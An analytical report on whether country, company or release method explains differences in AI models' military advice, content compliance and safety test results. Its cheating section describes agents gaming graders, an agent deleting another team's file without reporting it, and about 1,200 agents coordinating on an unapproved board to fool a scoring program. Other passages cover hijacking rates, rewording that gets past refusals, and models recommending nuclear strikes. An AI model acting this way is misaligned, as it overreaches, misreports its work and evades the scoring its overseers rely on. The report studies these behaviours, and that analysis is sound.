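Anthropic would not let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted the "any lawful use" clause from Hegseth's strategy, and the two sides argued through the first weeks of 2026.

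The department argued that Congress and the courts, rather than suppliers, should set limits on the military, and that officers cannot plan an operation if a supplier may object halfway through. Anthropic answered that today's models are not reliable enough to select and kill people unsupervised, and that surveillance law does not yet account for what AI can do with data the government can lawfully buy. More reliable models could eventually remove the first objection but not the second, which is about the law.

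On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth called the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for firms that might let a foreign adversary sabotage American systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement with Hegseth's department the same day. The attack on Iran began the next morning, while Claude was reportedly still running in Maven. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California blocked the label in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel one.

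Anthropic's limits probably would not have prevented something like the Minab strike. If a person approved the strike, as Amodei's account implies, the weapon was not fully autonomous, and the terms Anthropic had accepted allowed AI to recommend targets if a person approved them.

Mistral has openly sought military work. In February 2025 it partnered with Helsing, a German maker of military AI and drones, and in January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement that gives its services access to Mistral's models. The models appeal to France in large part because it can run them on its own computers, where no foreign government can switch them off.

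Chinese companies mostly deny military ties. When the Defense Department put Tencent on a list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, Tencent called it a mistake. Z.ai rejected the Commerce Department's claim, made the same month, that the company was helping to modernise China's army. Alibaba denied an allegation in a White House memo, reported by the Financial Times in November 2025, that it had helped the Chinese military against American targets.

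The American government has published little evidence for these claims, and it is, in a broad sense, a competitor of the companies. The companies' denials are also hard to test. Chinese law obliges companies to support state intelligence work, and a company that sells abroad has a strong reason to deny links that would drive away customers. An American developer, by contrast, can advertise a Pentagon contract as a mark of quality.

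A developer's intentions matter less when its model has open weights. The Chinese army can download a DeepSeek or Qwen model without asking, so DeepSeek could truthfully say it had no contract even if the army used its models. The army can also use foreign models this way. In 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese military described a tool they had built on Meta's Llama, although Meta's terms prohibited military use at the time.

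### Models in simulated crises

If officers ask a model for advice in a crisis, it matters whether the model tends to favour force. *Hawkish AI?*, an early comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tested models on more than 400 crisis scenarios. DeepSeek-V3 preferred escalation about as much as Gemini, Qwen2 and a small Llama model, and more than GPT-4o or Claude. CSIS presented this as a tendency DeepSeek shared with other Chinese models, but two of the three models DeepSeek most resembled were American. All of these models are long out of date.

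The same CSIS team ran a much larger test with Scale AI, a data company and Pentagon contractor. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave four American and four Chinese models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. In 76 of them, the model advises a nuclear-armed state in a crisis and chooses one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, or using them. The researchers varied the countries in the scenarios, shuffled the options and asked every question five times.

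The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in between 8% and 23% of their answers. The lowest and highest rates both came from Chinese models, Baidu's ERNIE and Z.ai's GLM. Almost all of these answers were threats, since every model chose a strike less than 2% of the time. Gemini chose a strike most often, at 1.9%, and Claude never did. Gemini also chose no escalation most often, at 58%.

The models were also inconsistent:

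| Model | Country | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear, some not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | United States | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | China | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | United States | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | United States | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | China | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | United States | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | China | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | China | 25% | 42% |

An officer who asked DeepSeek each crisis question five times would have received both nuclear and non-nuclear advice on 42% of them. The American models were more consistent on average, but Gemini accounts for much of the difference, and ERNIE was more consistent than three of the four American models. Jensen and colleagues do not attribute the differences to the developers' countries.

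The country receiving the advice affected the models' choices more than added warnings about national survival and possible nuclear strikes did. The models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different doctrines, and a quarter of the answers for China in a follow-up check cited its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The test did not compare the models with human experts, so it cannot show whether 8% or 23% is too high.

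A harsher test makes launching nuclear weapons the winning move. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. In one version, the country was already winning and had no need to launch. These are the launch rates in that version, over 30 runs each:

| Model | Country | English | Japanese |
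|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | United States | 7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | United States | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | United States | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 100% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | 100% | 87% |
| Qwen3-Max | China | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | 100% | 100% |

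The American models' launch rates span the full range, and the French model launched every time. Claude Sonnet's launch rate fell from 93% to 37% when Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model to reason in Japanese instead of English. Touchent did not test Chinese.

The high launch rates may simply reflect models playing the game well. The prompt described an academic board game, said that the model's leaders expected it to win, and never mentioned civilians. Touchent used a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons.

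A model can look cautious in one test format and aggressive in another. Claude looks cautious in both of these tests, but *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) pitted American models against each other in long simulated nuclear crises, and a Claude model used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, though it never started an all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end, with a median escalation score of 175 on a scale where 1,000 is strategic nuclear war, but its median rose to 900 in games with a deadline. The effect of the deadline is probably the most worrying result for armed forces that want AI in order to decide faster, and a test without time pressure would not have shown it.

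*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with American students in exercises closer to ordinary diplomacy, on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. In the first round, Gemini and Claude chose the same action as the students a little over half the time, while Qwen did so 32% of the time and Grok 25%. Every model chose more severe actions in the second round. The increase was largest for Mistral, the French model, and smallest for Qwen, the Chinese one.

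Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, had eight models play out a dispute over Greenland and inferred from their moves how much weight each gave to aims such as self-interest and respect for norms. The weights differed systematically between Chinese and Western models, but all eight models became more escalatory when the prompt raised the prospect of American coercion. The study covers a single crisis in which the United States is the aggressor, so it is limited evidence of how Chinese models would advise countries in other disputes.

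### The Trump–Xi understanding on military decisions

In November 2024, Presidents Biden of the United States and Xi of China jointly affirmed that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put this in a written statement, according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024).

In an interview after the Shenzhen talks two years later, Bessent described a much broader-sounding commitment to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. But he also described a narrower one in the same interview, according to AsiaOne, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

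The first promise would cover every strike, while the second could let an army automate thousands of small strikes, provided a person had ordered the campaign. Neither defines involvement, so the planning of the Minab strike would have satisfied both if an officer approved the target, however quickly.

The Chinese account is vaguer still. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article quotes nothing about military decisions, and the call could refer to civilian AI as easily as to weapons. The two armed forces had agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), but the item does not mention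 AI.

Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. So the two armies have no agreed wording to follow, and neither government could accuse the other of breaking it.

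## Whether country, company or release method explains the differences

A model's home country was a poor guide to whether it would recommend a nuclear strike, but a much better guide to whether it would help with a petition in Beijing. People who talk about national philosophies of AI usually mean that a government's priorities cause such patterns, not just that the patterns exist.

### The causal claim

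The claim is that a country's priorities change what its companies do, and so change how their models behave. On this view, if Beijing had ranked its aims differently, Chinese developers would have trained, tested or released their models differently, and those models would now answer some prompts differently.

Evidence for the first link has to show that a company acted because of its government. A safety policy that appears soon after a new law is only suggestive, since the company may have planned it anyway. The case is stronger if similar companies beyond that government's reach did not adopt such a policy.

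Testing the second link requires comparing the same model with and without the practice in question. Concordia tested DeepSeek V4 Pro this way and found it harder to jailbreak with guardrails than without them. The test does not show why DeepSeek built the guardrails.

Most national comparisons have evidence for neither link. They record a model's country and its behaviour, and skip the company in between.

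The clearest case with both links is American. The Commerce Department forced Claude Fable 5 off the market in June, and Anthropic then added a classifier to block the technique that had worried officials. The government thus changed how an AI product behaved in under three weeks, but nobody could have predicted this from the administration's stated priority of removing barriers to AI development.

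### What nine scores can show

In the Future of Life Institute's safety grades, the spread between Anthropic (2.66) and xAI (0.65) is about twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages. With so few companies, one arrival or departure moves that gap a long way:

| Companies included | American average | Chinese average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 1.78 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| Without xAI | 2.07 | 0.74 | 1.33 |
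| Without Anthropic | 1.57 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| With an invented Chinese company as good as Anthropic | 1.78 | 1.22 | 0.56 |
| Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

Comparing a spread with a gap between averages is slightly biased against the national explanation, because a spread depends on the two most extreme companies. A better check is to shuffle the country labels. There are 56 ways to label three of the eight companies "Chinese", and only three of them put the Chinese average at least 1.04 below the American one. One is the real labelling, and the other two label xAI "Chinese" in place of Alibaba or Z.ai. The gap is therefore probably not due to chance in which companies the index included.

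Even if the gap between countries is real, country may not be its cause. The four companies that keep their main models closed (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI) average 1.90 on the index. The five that have released the weights of major models (Meta, Mistral and the three Chinese companies) average 0.77. This gap of 1.13 is slightly larger than the one between America and China. The index alone is not enough to tell whether country or release method matters.

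This calculation can't include Europe because Mistral is the only European company in the index, and one company can't represent all of Europe. Judging the United States by xAI alone, for example, would lead to the conclusion that American companies are less careful than Chinese ones.

Researchers sometimes wrongly attribute a model's behaviour to where it was developed. Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, tested 20 models against Chinese content rules and found that Mistral's behaved unlike any Chinese or American model. They wrote that this "resonates with" the EU's distinctive role in AI governance. A simpler explanation, also in their discussion, is that the Mistral model dates from before 2024, when TC260 published its detailed requirements. Yi-34B, a Chinese model of the same age, also did badly.

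### How often agents cheat

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets a good score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the job. The agent might tamper with the program that grades it or cross a boundary it was supposed to respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

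Gray Swan gave 20 models 25 such scenarios and repeated each variant five times. These five results cover nearly the whole range:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

All five models are American. The two from Google DeepMind are almost 55 percentage points apart, so even the developer is not a reliable guide to a model's result.

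The Chinese results fall within the American range. Faisal reports that four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, places open-weight models from Z.ai, Moonshot and the American company Nvidia among the worst performers, though they did better than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Neither article mentions a European model.

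Small differences in the table mean little. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the plausible range runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But a margin of that size cannot explain the gap between 4.1% and 50.9%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers and has worked with Nvidia on new benchmarks. There is no obvious sign that it favored Nvidia, whose model came last in the tracker's hijacking test.

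Another reason for some caution about OpenAI's first place is that, in the Hugging Face incident of July, about 1,200 of its agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board about how to fool a test's scoring program. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in its newer models, or the tracker's small office tasks may be less likely than a hard test to prompt cheating.

Other cheating tests can't easily supply the missing comparison between countries. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models, but DeepSeek was the only Chinese developer included. UK AISI counts an action as cheating only if it falls outside the task's scope or the rules explicitly prohibit it. It treats its totals as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases.

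### Open weights

Release method is the strongest alternative to country as an explanation for the differences. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the provider's filters and can often train away its refusals. The provider cannot see the prompts, so it cannot notice suspicious patterns or close the user's account. If researchers later find a weakness, the provider can release a better version, but the old copies will still work.

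None of this depends on the developer's nationality, but weaker safeguards can look like a Chinese trait because so many leading open models are Chinese. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight, according to Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

An American open-weight model is the obvious check. Gray Swan tried 15 different hijacking attacks and estimated the chance that at least one would succeed:

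| Model | Country | Weights | Chance of hijacking within 15 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | United States | Open | 94.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | China | Open | 64.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google DeepMind) | United States | Closed | 2.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | United States | Closed | 2.3% |

Nvidia's open American model was easier to hijack than the Chinese company Moonshot's. If country were the main cause, Nvidia's model should have resembled Google's. This result would be expected if release method mattered more than country, but a single American model cannot prove that openness is the cause.

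It is less clear why openness would matter for hijacking. Publishing a model's weights does not in itself make the model more likely to obey an instruction hidden in an email. Closed models may have extra filters, or the companies that sell them may spend more on training against such attacks.

Testing one model in both forms could separate these explanations, provided nothing else changes. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service with the filter on, and on another company's computers without it. But the model reasoned before answering only on Moonshot's service, so a difference in results could come from the reasoning or the filter.

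Weaker safeguards sometimes help defenders. After the July attack, Hugging Face tried to analyse the malicious code with commercial American models, but their safeguards blocked some of the analysis. Hall reports that its staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

### Money, customers and borrowed data

Better-funded companies can hire more safety researchers, and more advanced models may better understand what people want. Gray Swan's results offer some support for this. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, while its successor, Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far less often than the earlier Gemini 3.8 Flash.

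Capability does not bring safety by itself. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which describes Concordia's results from 2025, found that models trained to reason step by step were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. Risk also changed differently among companies in the same country. In the United States, the risk from GPT and Claude stayed low while Grok's loss-of-control risk rose sharply. In China, Tencent's Hunyuan became much riskier in biology, while DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models improved after an early spike in risk. Money isn't sufficient either, since xAI is well funded and still failed the safety index.

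Pressure from customers is another possible cause. A business loses money when an agent deletes the wrong files, so a company that sells agents to businesses has a reason to prevent this whatever its government wants. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch he hopes published scores will make developers compete on safety. Customer pressure would help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places in the cheating test. It explains much less about the results of Google, which also sells to businesses, or Mistral, which has business customers but came last in the index.

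Training data also complicates the national explanation, because it crosses borders. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Naseh and colleagues that DeepSeek R1's censorship carries over to models distilled from it, and treats this as a sign that the restrictions come from training and not only from filters. An American company that trained a model on R1's answers could therefore import Chinese political restrictions without any order from Beijing.

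Ordinary web text may have a similar effect. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) cites a finding that Western models also avoid topics banned in China when people ask in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, but not when they ask in Traditional Chinese, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. This is probably because the models learned Simplified Chinese partly from censored websites. If so, the Chinese government influenced these models through the text it left online rather than through Chinese AI companies. A comparison by country would miss this influence because it affects both Chinese and Western models.

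### Where a national cause is most and least convincing

The best evidence for a national cause comes from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues changed only the place names in political requests. Four Chinese models refused requests set in China 62 percentage points more often than requests set in a foreign democracy. Liu and colleagues compared each model with itself, so differences in developer, capability or release method cannot explain the gap.

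Some details fit the national explanation less well. Refusals depended on location in American models too, though much less. The difference in refusals between requests about China and requests about a foreign country was also about 42 points smaller when Liu and colleagues asked in Chinese, even though most Chinese users and regulators would ask in Chinese. This is partly because the models more often deflected questions in Chinese instead of refusing them, but counting deflections as refusals did not remove the difference between languages. Liu and colleagues say their experiment cannot show that regulation is the cause.

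Another of their results suggests how regulation might shape the way models refuse. When they had a program rephrase the English requests that Chinese models had refused, the models complied 74.5% of the time. China's filing rules set pass marks for refusing a list of test questions, and a developer that trained its model mainly to pass would probably end up with one that refuses the expected wording but complies when the request is reworded. This is a guess about developers' motives, but it explains why rephrasing worked so often, which general caution does not.

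Cui and colleagues add some support from a wider range of topics. They asked 20 models 2,303 questions in Chinese, including 203 on China's constitution, and judged whether each answer met TC260's requirements. Chinese models did better on average in all six categories. Their lead was largest on the constitution and "socialist core values", where Chinese law has unusual requirements, and narrow on commercial matters, where laws in most countries are similar.

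Five of the 11 foreign models met the standard required by the Chinese internet regulator, even though a model's country of origin should matter most for compliance with national rules. Claude 4.5 scored 98.3%, slightly higher than Alibaba's Qwen3 at 98.0%. Anthropic did not train Claude to satisfy the Chinese regulator, so a model can comply with a country's rules without those rules being the reason.

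Country is least convincing as an explanation for differences in cheating and hijacking. None of the Chinese, European or American rules described so far sets a passing score for either, so it isn't clear how a government would have made its country's models better or worse. Gray Swan's results also count against a national cause, since American models are at both the top and bottom of each of its tables.

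For Europe, even the first link is weak. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores how much developers disclose, found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored an average of 11.2 points higher than those that had not. But signing is voluntary, and more open companies may have found it easier to sign. The index describes the EU's rules as having had minimal effect so far, because fines were not yet possible and the code came out midway through the study. It identifies one likely effect, which is that Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework, matching a category in the code. Because Google is an American company, this is evidence that European law affects developers who sell in Europe, not that European developers are different.

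### Testing models before and after a law

The most direct way to find out whether a law changes models is to test them before and after it takes effect. A simple comparison would be misleading, because models change all the time for other reasons. The tester therefore also needs companies that the law does not cover. If *A* stands for the companies under the law and *B* for the others, the estimated effect is

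(*A* after − *A* before) − (*B* after − *B* before)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese models refuse 40% of a set of political questions before a new law and 70% after it, while American models rise from 10% to 15%. Chinese refusals rose by 30 points, but 5 of those points probably reflect a trend that affected models in both countries, which leaves 25 to attribute to the law.

Cui and colleagues' results show why the second group matters. Yi-34B, released before TC260's requirements, gave acceptable answers 73.2% of the time, while the much newer Qwen3 did so 98.0% of the time. The requirements may not explain this difference, because recent Claude and GPT models also do well without having to follow Chinese rules.

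No published study appears to have run such a test around a change in AI law. The closest work follows companies instead. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok's handling of political questions changed between two releases. The researcher could detect the change only because they had saved the earlier release's answers to the same scripted conversations. The change did not show in the average score if refusals counted as neutral answers. Nobody outside xAI can tell whether the company intended the change, and no law explains it. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that a company can change a model's politics on its own initiative as easily as a state can demand it.

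*Silent Revision* (2026) measures changes that frontier developers made to their safety frameworks without announcing them. Researchers could extend this kind of study to test whether companies revise their promises more often around the date of a new law.

A proper test would face some practical problems. Companies often prepare for a law before it takes effect, which makes the "before" results look too good. They may also release one version worldwide, so that the law changes the models in the comparison group too. Outsiders can't test old closed models once providers withdraw them, but they can still test old open-weight models because downloaded copies don't change.

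The EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems give researchers a good opportunity to compare recruitment tools sold under different rules, because tools launched before the December 2027 deadline can stay on sale under the old conditions. Researchers could send the same invented job applications to tools launched just before and just after the deadline, and to similar tools sold only outside Europe. They have about a year to record how the current tools behave.
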